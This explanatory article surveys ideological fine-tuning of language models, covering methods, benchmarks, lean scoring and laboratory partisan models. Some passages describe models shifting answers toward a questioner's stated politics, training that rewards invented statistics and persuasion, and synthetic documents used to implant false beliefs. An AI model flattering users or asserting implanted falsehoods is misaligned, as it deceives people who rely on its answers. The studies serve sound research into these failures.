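# Ideological fine-tuning of language models and its cost in truthfulness and capability

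## What ideological fine-tuning is and how its costs are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine those predictions. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from a huge collection of web pages and books. Further rounds of training then turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Ideological fine-tuning is further training of an existing model so that its answers favour a political camp, such as a party, a government, or the left or right. Researchers have done this to create models for experiments, and developers and governments have done it to systems that the public uses.

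Training that changes what a model recommends on taxes might also change what it states about tax revenue, how sure it sounds, or how well it does arithmetic. Researchers look for such side effects by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model, which here means the model just before ideological fine-tuning, including any earlier training. (Many technical papers use "base model" only for a model fresh from pretraining.) Several studies find that base models lean left, so the base model is a starting point for comparison rather than a neutral reference.

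### How a model acquires a side

The crudest method is continued pretraining. The trainer collects partisan text, such as opinion columns, speeches and forum threads, and continues training the model to predict the next word in it. Nobody labels any answers as correct. The model picks up vocabulary, associations and factual claims together, in whatever mix the text contains. The technique is routine outside politics. For example, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) trained a model this way on about 1.6 million legal case summaries, hoping to make it better at law.

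Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a question ("Should the government raise the minimum wage?") with an answer that someone with the chosen ideology might give. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each word of the answer more probable, given the question and the words before it. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used this method to steer models towards chosen positions on the political spectrum.

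Preference training works with pairs of answers to the same question and a label for the better one. In the older version, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out step by step, the labels first go into a reward model, a second model that scores answers. It usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

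P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

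When preference training is used for political ends, labellers choose the answer in each pair that suits the favoured political side, and the data does not record why they chose it. If a labeller picks a partisan answer with a false statistic over a neutral answer with the true figure, training rewards both the slant and the false statistic.

Any of these methods can change all the weights (full fine-tuning) or only a small add-on. The usual add-on is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each large table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A square table 12,288 numbers wide has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank two have 49,152 between them. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was, and subtracting BA later restores the original. A small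 add-on can still change behaviour substantially. When a study uses LoRA for one model and full fine-tuning for another, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. For example, in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) made left and right copies of a small Llama model with LoRA, and of GPT-3.5 with what they describe as full fine-tuning.

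Role-play prompting tells a model to answer as, say, a conservative or a socialist without changing its weights, and the effect ends with the conversation. If a model gets more facts wrong when prompted to speak as a partisan, then similar errors after fine-tuning may come from the persona (the kind of speaker whose voice and views the answers imply) and need not mean that training has erased any knowledge. Researchers can also use a control model, a copy trained in the same way on comparable data without the political slant, to test whether any fine-tuning of that length and kind would have done the same damage.

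### Values and checkable claims

"Taxes should fall" states a value. No measurement can refute it, so a model that moves from rejecting it to endorsing it has not made an error. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that questions of value often have no single correct answer to score against. "This tax cut paid for itself" is a factual claim that the government took in at least as much revenue with the cut as it would have without it. Economists have to estimate what revenue would have been without the cut, so the claim can be hard to check and estimates can differ, but it is still either true or false.

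Most real political answers contain both factual claims and value judgments. A recommendation normally rests on a belief about effects ("taxes should fall, because the last cut paid for itself"), so a single mark cannot cover the whole sentence. "The freer the market, the freer the people", a statement from a popular political questionnaire, looks like an empirical generalisation, but whether it is true depends on what one means by "freer". Judging "The rich are too highly taxed", from the same questionnaire, requires a tax figure and a standard of fairness. An answer can also consist entirely of true sentences but cover only half the evidence, and counting false statements will not detect the omission.

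A study of accuracy has to score only the part of an answer that can be checked. Otherwise it measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Wachter and colleagues criticise bias tests that give a point whenever the output matches an "expert" answer and then report the total as accuracy.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and general capability

Factual accuracy is the share of checkable questions or claims that a model gets right. Truthfulness is avoiding false statements, including widely believed ones, even when that means answering "I don't know". A model that answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, is 60% accurate and 60% truthful. A model that gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 40 is less accurate (50%) but more truthful (90%). A partisan copy of a model that declines less often than the original could therefore be less truthful without having lost any knowledge.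 A model can also know about a falsehood without asserting it. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but should not state it as true half the time.

General capability is performance on tasks without political content, such as mathematics, logic and coding. Studies of partisan models mostly measure truthfulness and capability with standard benchmarks, often TruthfulQA, MMLU and GSM8K, rather than new tests.

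*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduces a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. It tests whether a model repeats falsehoods because people often write them. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3, a leading model at the time, and removed those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 questions and added 380 more without this filter. The questions cover topics such as cracked knuckles, broken mirrors and what cold weather outside tells us about global warming. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question. For this reason, the benchmark also measures whether answers are informative.

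TruthfulQA covers each subject only shallowly, and it doesn't test long articles or extended conversations, where a partisan model would probably do much of its persuading. Lin and colleagues estimate that readers would dispute their marking on 2% to 6% of questions, so a difference of a point or two between models may mean little. Their automatic alternative to human marking is less reliable on long and heavily qualified answers. Fine-tuning can easily change how long and how hedged a model's answers are, so it could change the score without changing how truthful the answers are.

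MMLU, a test by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from algebra to professional medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The subjects include government, US foreign policy, macroeconomics and security studies, but the questions cover textbook material that people of all political camps mostly agree on, such as the branches of government or the meaning of soft power. The model only has to pick a letter, and it can pick the right one and still write a false paragraph on the same subject. The average score can also obscure losses in a few subjects. A fall of 10 points in those four subjects alone would lower an equally weighted average over all 57 by 0.7 of a point.

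GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Scores can show whether training has damaged a model's ability to complete a short calculation. They don't measure knowledge of political facts, so a partisan model with an unchanged score may still be wrong about crime, migration or the deficit. The test portion has about 1,000 problems, so a model that solves 80% of them has a sampling error of roughly 2.5 points either way. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, so a strong model near the maximum score could lose some ability at harder reasoning without its score changing.

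### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers measure confidence using either the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer or a percentage it gives in its written output. The two can differ, so a study should report which one it used.

The common summary of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 100 at 60% confidence and 60 are right, that group has no gap, and the expected calibration error over all 200 answers is 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues report a variant that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the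 square root of the average, which gives large gaps more weight. On the same 200 answers it comes to about 14 points, so figures from the two measures are not interchangeable.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. If it answers yes-or-no questions by coin toss and reports 50% confidence, its calibration error is zero. A useful comparison therefore reports both calibration and accuracy, before and after training, and separately for political and non-political questions. It also needs a control model trained for as many passes over its data as the partisan model, because Cobbe and colleagues observed that repeated passes over the same mathematics problems made a model overconfident.

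### Scoring political lean

Researchers test whether a model has taken a side by computing a lean score, a number that places its answers between left and right. Each study uses its own scale and sign convention, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

The most popular instrument is the Political Compass Test, a public web questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It gives two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). The site keeps its formula private, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 randomly completed questionnaires. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Switching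 from one extreme reply to the other moves the relevant score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. Random answers score near the centre, so a model that training had damaged until it picked replies at random would look moderate.

Forced choice is the better-known problem. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the four replies. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of the ten models they tried gave no valid reply to about a quarter of the statements. When they asked two of the models for free text instead, both switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on roughly a third of the statements. Wording also mattered. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state"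 its opinion. These are old models, but Debevc and colleagues report that instructions, language and answer format strongly affect newer ones too. The defence of the questionnaire is mainly practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed replies lose much of a model's reasoning, but uses them because the experiment involved millions of responses.

Survey questions let researchers compare a model's answers with those of real people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's American panel to measure whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. This gives "left" and "right" a definite meaning, though only an American one. The lean score still depends on context, so it describes how a model answers a particular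 kind of questioner. On the 500 most partisan questions, six models sided with Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. That fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

The remaining option is to let the model write freely and have another language model, the judge, grade the text. This can work well for simple labels. Röttger and colleagues checked GPT-4's sorting of answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither" against 200 human labels and found 99% to 100% agreement. Rozado's judge matched his own ratings 93% of the time for chat models, but only 56% for models that had only been pretrained, whose answers were often incoherent. Grading how left-wing an essay sounds is harder, and Wachter and colleagues complain that many such judges have never been validated. A judge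 also has its own political lean. If it treats moderately left-wing prose as neutral, it will overstate how far right-wing fine-tuning moved a model and understate how far left-wing fine-tuning did. Having both left-wing and right-wing people rate a sample of the same texts would expose much of this bias.

Even a reliable shift in the score does not prove that political content caused it. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four models on political and neutral datasets and found significant movement on the Political Compass about as often after neutral training as after political training. Their political data was not written to promote one camp, and they counted how often scores moved but did not compare how far, so a deliberate effort to push a model left or right may well have a clearer effect. Measuring that effect still requires a control model fine-tuned on neutral data, because a comparison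 with the base model alone can't show how much of the movement any fine-tuning would have produced.

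## Why political training might cost accuracy, and why it might not

A partisan model may get more facts wrong than its base model for at least four reasons. Training may have displaced old knowledge, or the partisan examples may have contained falsehoods. The model may have learned to imitate a typical partisan, including that person's mistakes. Or the training may have rewarded agreement or persuasion over truth. These causes can occur together, but each would produce a different pattern of errors, so experiments can tell them apart.

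### Forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that also hold unrelated knowledge. Political answers are very different from the arithmetic problems and science questions in standard benchmarks, so nothing in the training data corrects the model if it gets worse at those. If this explanation is right, the damage doesn't depend on the political content, and the same amount of training on restaurant reviews would do similar damage.

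Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for something that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. The best predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had drifted from the base model's. They measured drift as a KL divergence, which for a single question is

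KL = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over possible answers y, p is the base model's probability for an answer and q is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose a base model is equally likely to support or oppose a tax cut. Training it to support the cut 90% of the time gives a divergence of 0.51, and training it to do so 99% of the time gives 1.61. A model that almost never departs from its side has therefore drifted about three times as far as one that sometimes does.

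Drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models tested. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning also drifted further and forgot more than models that reached the same score on the new task through reinforcement learning. But the relationship may be weaker than this suggests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and losses on other tasks, and more drift did not always mean more forgetting.

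A lower score also doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. In one experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an earlier task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, but the researchers could recover almost all of it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used invented biographies to work out how this happens. When the answers to the new facts all come from one part of the vocabulary, training shifts the model's internal representations of the old facts in a common direction. This hides the old answers but preserves the differences between the representations, so subtracting the shift recovers the answers. Smaller changes to individual facts build up more slowly and do lasting damage. Partisan answers resemble one another in tone and conclusion, so they might also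 produce a common shift, but that is a guess based on experiments with biographies.

If forgetting is the main cause, a control model with the same amount of drift should lose about as much accuracy as the partisan one, and left-wing and right-wing copies should lose about equally. If only the partisan copy loses accuracy, something other than forgetting is causing the loss. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows why the control matters. Training models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lowered their truthfulness on TruthfulQA, but training them on the same amount of Reddit text lowered it to a similar extent.

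The losses may differ by subject. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted individual questions that went from right to wrong, because a model that loses ten answers and gains ten others has an unchanged average. They also subtracted the changes they would expect from guessing. If a model guesses at random between two options both before and after training, 25% of its answers will go from right to wrong by chance. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but instruction tuning produced peaks in culture and general knowledge. Neutral training could therefore hurt political knowledge more than arithmetic, so if a partisan model shows this pattern, the political content of its training is not necessarily the cause.

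### False statements in the training data

A model trained on partisan examples also learns any false statistics in them. The resulting errors should cluster around the claims in the data and closely related ones.

How deeply a model absorbs such claims depends on how the trainer presents them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model used plausible falsehoods in practical tasks and in rough estimates several logical steps removed from them, and it usually stuck to them when told to reason from first principles. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, held up much less well. Invented crime rates or budget figures seem closer to the plausible kind, so a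 partisan corpus that repeats them in many forms could probably implant them.

Training on short question-and-answer examples can change a model's written answers without overwriting its knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave similarly wrong free-text answers to new questions, but still assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in multiple-choice tests. Its MMLU scores hardly changed, so a study that used only multiple-choice tests could have missed the damage.

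The direct test is to delete the false sentences from the partisan data, keep the slant and train again. The extra errors should disappear if the false sentences caused them and remain if something else did.

### Taking on a partisan's persona

Training on partisan data might make a model less accurate even if the data contains no false sentences. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of speaker, and predicting it well requires some representation of who is speaking. *PICLe* (2024) formalises this by treating a model's output as a weighted mixture of personas, with a prompt shifting the weights. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to training. They predict that training an assistant on an answer will also make it resemble, in other ways, the sort of character who would give that answer. One of their examples is a model that learned to use archaic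 bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

Research on human opinion gives some reason to expect factual errors to accompany values. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. He argued that constraint comes less from logic than from a social process in which a few people assemble ideas into packages and others learn which ideas go together. His example was the Shakers, a religious community that withdrew from the world and dressed plainly. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to be hostile to technology, but they prized it and built a prototype washing machine.

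The packages can include beliefs about facts. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (PsyPost, 2020) describes a study in which Democrats and Republicans differed substantially over which political statements were true. The researchers offered some participants an incentive for correct answers, and concluded that the divide was not just people cheering for their side. Such a gap doesn't show which party is wrong more often, since that depends on the statements chosen.

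The comparison with people has limits. Coppock and Green (2022) note that Converse himself found only weak correlations between ordinary people's views on different policies, so these views may be closely linked only among committed partisans. Models also don't seem to share the psychology behind human partisanship. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of how party loyalty affects people's reasoning. The models had no assigned personas, and their answers did not follow the human pattern. The persona explanation requires only that a camp's values and its errors be correlated in the training text.

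An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model's pretraining text came from members of camp A, neutral speakers and members of camp B. A trainer fine-tunes the model on three answers that express values typical of camp A and make no factual claims. The last column gives the chance that each kind of speaker denies an established fact that the fine-tuning never mentions.

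| Speaker | Weight before training | Chance of giving the trained answer | Weight after three answers | Chance of denying the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Camp B | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each group's starting weight by its chance of giving the trained answer, once per example, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After three examples, camp A gets 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512, neutral speakers get 0.3 × 0.3³ = 0.0081 and camp B gets 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.0006. The total is 0.0599, so camp A's share is about 0.85. Before training, the model denies the fact with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 9%. That rises to 22% after one answer, 36% after two and 44% after three, even though none of the training examples is false. The model also becomes more accurate about facts that camp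 B tends to deny. If the last column were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 instead, the error rate would fall from 33% to 4%.

The example assumes that fine-tuning reweights a fixed set of speakers as Bayes' rule would, and that the model then copies their errors at the same rates. Either assumption could be wrong. The example also treats the three answers as independent evidence, although three rewordings of one opinion would provide little more evidence than a single statement of it. The result depends most on camp A's 50% denial rate. If its members denied the fact only 10% of the time, as neutral speakers do, the error rate after training would be about 10%. Real training text also contains other clues about who is speaking. Academic prose, for instance, might point to camp A's economists rather than its talk-show hosts.

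Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on false answers to part of TruthfulQA. Its truthfulness on the remaining, factually unrelated questions fell from 39% to 10%. Training on true answers raised it to 74%, though some of that gain may have occurred because "no" is often the right answer on this benchmark. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on false answers clearly lowered truthfulness, from 54% to 31%, while training on true answers raised it only to 59%, within the margin of error. Training on a same-sized set of ordinary trivia questions also lowered the TruthfulQA score, to 24%.

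Those false answers were false by design, so they don't show that accurate but slanted data has the same effect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, come closer. They trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine, and its score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58, while its GSM8K score stayed within a point of the baseline. A copy trained on false food-safety advice lost 16 points on GSM8K. (Their economics data also moved GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated political topics.)

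The direction of such effects can be hard to guess from stereotypes. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, expected a model that preferred coastal teams to become more liberal and one that preferred Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative lean.

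If persona inference is the main cause, a partisan model should make its camp's typical errors on subjects absent from training, and should improve on facts the other camp tends to deny. Left-wing and right-wing copies should therefore fail on different questions. The errors should also increase as the persona gets stronger, since *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that how often a trained persona appears in its own domain often predicts how often it appears in others. The explanation is wrong if both copies fail on the same questions, or if neither fails more often on claims its own camp denies.

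Role-play prompting should produce some of the same errors in the unchanged base model, and it can also lower reasoning scores. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models scored 33% lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than when told to answer as an able-bodied one.

### Rewards for agreement or persuasion

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that labellers in preference training give an answer two points for taking the favoured side and one point for a correct figure. A partisan answer with a wrong figure then scores one point more than a neutral answer with the right one, so labellers choose it about 73% of the time. When both answers take the favoured side, labellers choose the accurate one at the same rate, because it also scores one point more. The incentive to state falsehoods comes from pairs in which one answer takes the favoured side and the other is more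 accurate, so removing those pairs should remove most of the incentive.

Reinforcement learning can produce falsehoods that weren't in the training data, because the model generates its own answers during training. If an invented statistic earns a higher score, similar inventions become more common. Training a model to persuade people creates the same risk when a false argument convinces more of them than a true one.

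This explanation predicts that models will make more false claims that favour the rewarded side or please the listener as training continues. General capability could stay intact, especially as Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. A model that invented more political statistics while its mathematics and MMLU scores stayed the same would support the explanation. It would be less convincing if supervised fine-tuning on accurate partisan answers produced just as many errors. Agreement with the user is weaker evidence, because it could come from a reward for pleasing people or from imitating conversations between people who agree. Either could explain why Törnberg and Schimmel's models moved towards the asker's stated politics.

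### Why accuracy might survive

Holding a political value doesn't commit a person to particular factual claims. Someone can want lower taxes on principle and accept that the last tax cut lost revenue, or want higher taxes and accept that the last increase discouraged investment. A trainer can therefore write a dataset in which every answer takes a side and every checkable sentence is true.

Such a dataset could also break the correlation behind the persona effect. Suppose that, in the example above, half of camp A's speakers always deny the fact and the other half never do. After the three original answers, the trainer adds one that takes camp A's side and states the fact correctly. This answer rules out the deniers, so the error rate drops from 44% to about 1%. Camp A's total weight rises to 0.90, so the model keeps its politics. Whether this would protect other facts depends on whether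 people who are honest about one inconvenient fact tend to be honest about others. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn truthfulness as a general trait, though their data was not partisan.

Giving a model a political slant may also take very little training. Graham and colleagues used only 50 to 200 examples per dataset, and Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in instruction-tuned models trained on small datasets. Such training could change a model's answers to value questions while leaving most of its factual knowledge intact.

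Models can also voice a view without losing the knowledge that contradicts it. When Slocum and colleagues used prompts to make a model assert false facts, it often abandoned those claims when challenged. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested fact-checking bots designed to seem left-wing or right-wing. The left-wing bot labelled 88% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the study and whether the headlines were true, and the right-wing bot 80% to 91%. Both were usually right, but the figures don't show how either would have scored without its slant.

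Training a model to make false statements may make it behave worse in other areas if it retains the true information. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models to assert false versions of 12 recent events. The models that internally still favoured the true version gave more misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to unrelated questions. Training a model to express a pure value judgment should not create the same conflict with stored facts, but the experiment did not test value judgments.

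Political training could raise accuracy if the base model's errors lean one way. In the invented example, camp B starts with 60% of the weight. On a test split equally between facts that camp A tends to deny and facts that camp B tends to deny, the base model gets 21% wrong and the model trained towards camp A gets 24% wrong. Three answers that neutral speakers give with probability 0.8, and each camp gives with probability 0.1, would cut the error rate to 10%.

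Real models may have lopsided errors of this kind. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) describes a test with loaded questions about German parties. When a GPT model had strong and correct knowledge of the subject, it rejected 57% of false claims about the far-right AfD and 52% of those about the left-wing Die Linke, its two highest rates. It also held false beliefs more often about left-leaning parties than about right-leaning ones. Training it to reject falsehoods about every party equally often could make it more neutral and more accurate, although the researchers were not sure that political bias caused the difference.

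## Partisan models built in the laboratory and tested on facts and reasoning

Most researchers who have built partisan models checked only whether the model's politics had shifted. Two of the six experiments in the table below also tested accuracy or reasoning. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained copies of an early language model on left-wing and right-wing text, then tested them on detecting hate speech and misinformation. In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) asked politically slanted chat models logic and factual questions.

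The other four studies measured political lean or style. Rozado made left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) did the same with two open models. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) trained models for five positions on the US political spectrum. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) trained models to write British parliamentary speeches.

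| Experiment | Models trained | Data | Method | Tests of lean | Tests of accuracy or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | RoBERTa, GPT-2 | News articles, Reddit posts | Continued pretraining | Political Compass | Hate speech and misinformation detection (RoBERTa only) |
| Rozado, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Magazines, books, model-written answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 11 political questionnaires | None |
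| Agiza and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Social media posts, model-written answers | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Political Compass, GPT-4 as judge | None |
| Paschalides and colleagues, 2025 | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Politicians' statements, manifestos, bills | Supervised fine-tuning | Statement ranking, quizzes, simulated bill sponsorship | None |
| Koniaris and colleagues, 2025 | Five models with 6 to 9 billion parameters | UK parliamentary speeches | Supervised fine-tuning | Similarity to each party's real speeches | None (language quality only) |
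| Korver and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | PoliTune's answer pairs | DPO | Political Compass, three judge models | MMLU logic, parts of TruthfulQA |

### Models tested only for their politics

Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers written by GPT-3.5. RightWingGPT was trained on *National Review* and *The American Conservative*, writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and right-leaning answers from the same model. Each dataset had more than 30,000 snippets and about 7 million tokens (words or word fragments). A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on texts meant to reconcile the two sides. On the questionnaires, the first two moved to their intended sides and the third ended up nearer the centre. All three had the same starting model and training method,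 so Rozado could have used a factual test to compare left with right, with DepolarizingGPT as a rough control, but didn't run one.

PoliTune matters more here because its data was also used to fine-tune the models that Korver and colleagues tested. Agiza and colleagues collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit communities. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, selected posts that expressed the intended ideology and wrote a question that each post could answer. It then wrote two answers to each question, one for the favoured side and one for the other. This produced 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning pairs for DPO.

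They had the larger model write new answers because training on the posts themselves gave poor results. When they asked one such copy of Llama whether controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, it strongly agreed, saying that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy.

One of the published right-leaning pairs shows how preference training can reward bad habits along with a political slant. The question is how the speaker makes sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. In the rejected answer, the speaker cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. In the preferred answer, the speaker uses primary documents, research from think tanks that share the speaker's values, and news from Fox and Breitbart. The rejected answer also names the *New York Times* and the BBC, so a model could learn from this pair to avoid those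 outlets, to avoid cross-checking, or both. A factual test could have shown whether the training had any of these effects, but Agiza and colleagues measured only political lean.

Paschalides and colleagues started from about 250,000 statements by 447 American politicians. They sorted the politicians into five groups, from progressive left to conservative right, according to which bills they had sponsored, and fine-tuned a copy of each model for each group. Fine-tuning separated the models' positions much more than instructions did. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, the average gap between the progressive-left and centre versions was 2.44 points when the researchers only told the models which position to take, and 7.38 points after fine-tuning.

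Their training data included a task in which the model had to name the policy area of a bill in Congress. The Congressional Research Service had labelled the bills by hand, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. Testing the fine-tuned models on new bills would have shown whether a partisan slant makes a model misread legislation, but the researchers used bills in their tests only to ask whether the model would co-sponsor them.

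The British models are a borderline case of ideological fine-tuning. Koniaris and colleagues collected almost 448,000 speeches from 11 parties and other parliamentary groups and trained each model on 80% of them. Each training example named the speaker's affiliation, so a single model can generate speeches for any of these groups on request. The scores measure fluency and resemblance to the party's real speeches, so a speech with an invented unemployment figure could score as well as one with the correct figure.

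### Detecting hate speech and misinformation

Feng and colleagues worked mainly with RoBERTa, a model from 2019 that fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. They collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, along with Reddit posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political communities, and filtered out text that looked hateful. They then continued pretraining a separate copy of RoBERTa on each of the six collections. The largest change they highlight came from left-wing Reddit, which moved the model's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and the average change in social score was 1.60 points for Reddit and 0.64 for news.

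In the second stage, they trained the original RoBERTa and the four partisan copies as classifiers, using the same labelled examples and settings for all five. One task was to recognise hate speech, using two versions of a large dataset. The other was to separate true from false political claims rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with about 20,700 claims for training and 5,900 for testing. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on the two classes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the original model.

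| Version of RoBERTa | Hate speech (Hate-Identity) | Hate speech (Hate-Demographic) | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left-wing news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84* |
| Right-wing news | 88.45 | 89.30* | 86.51* |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.34* | 89.87 | 86.01* |

On hate speech, every partisan copy stayed within a point of the original. On misinformation, three of the four copies did significantly worse, although the researchers describe overall performance as consistent on both tasks. The error rate rose from 11.2% for the original to 13.5% for the copy trained on right-wing news and 14.0% for the one trained on right-wing Reddit, or about 20% to 25% more mistakes.

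The text's political leaning affected scores more than its source did. Right-wing copies scored about 2 points below left-wing copies trained on the same kind of source, while Reddit copies scored 0.5 to 0.8 of a point below news copies from the same side. The left-wing news copy lost almost nothing, so extra training on news need not lower scores much in itself. Feng and colleagues had also trained copies on centrist news and non-political Reddit text, which could have tested this directly, but they left those copies out of the detection tasks. The scores measure agreement with PolitiFact's verdicts, so a critic who thinks its ratings favour one party would interpret the gap between left and right differently.

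The averages hide larger differences between groups. The next table shows how well each partisan copy detected hate speech against different targets.

| Target | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
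| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Latino people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
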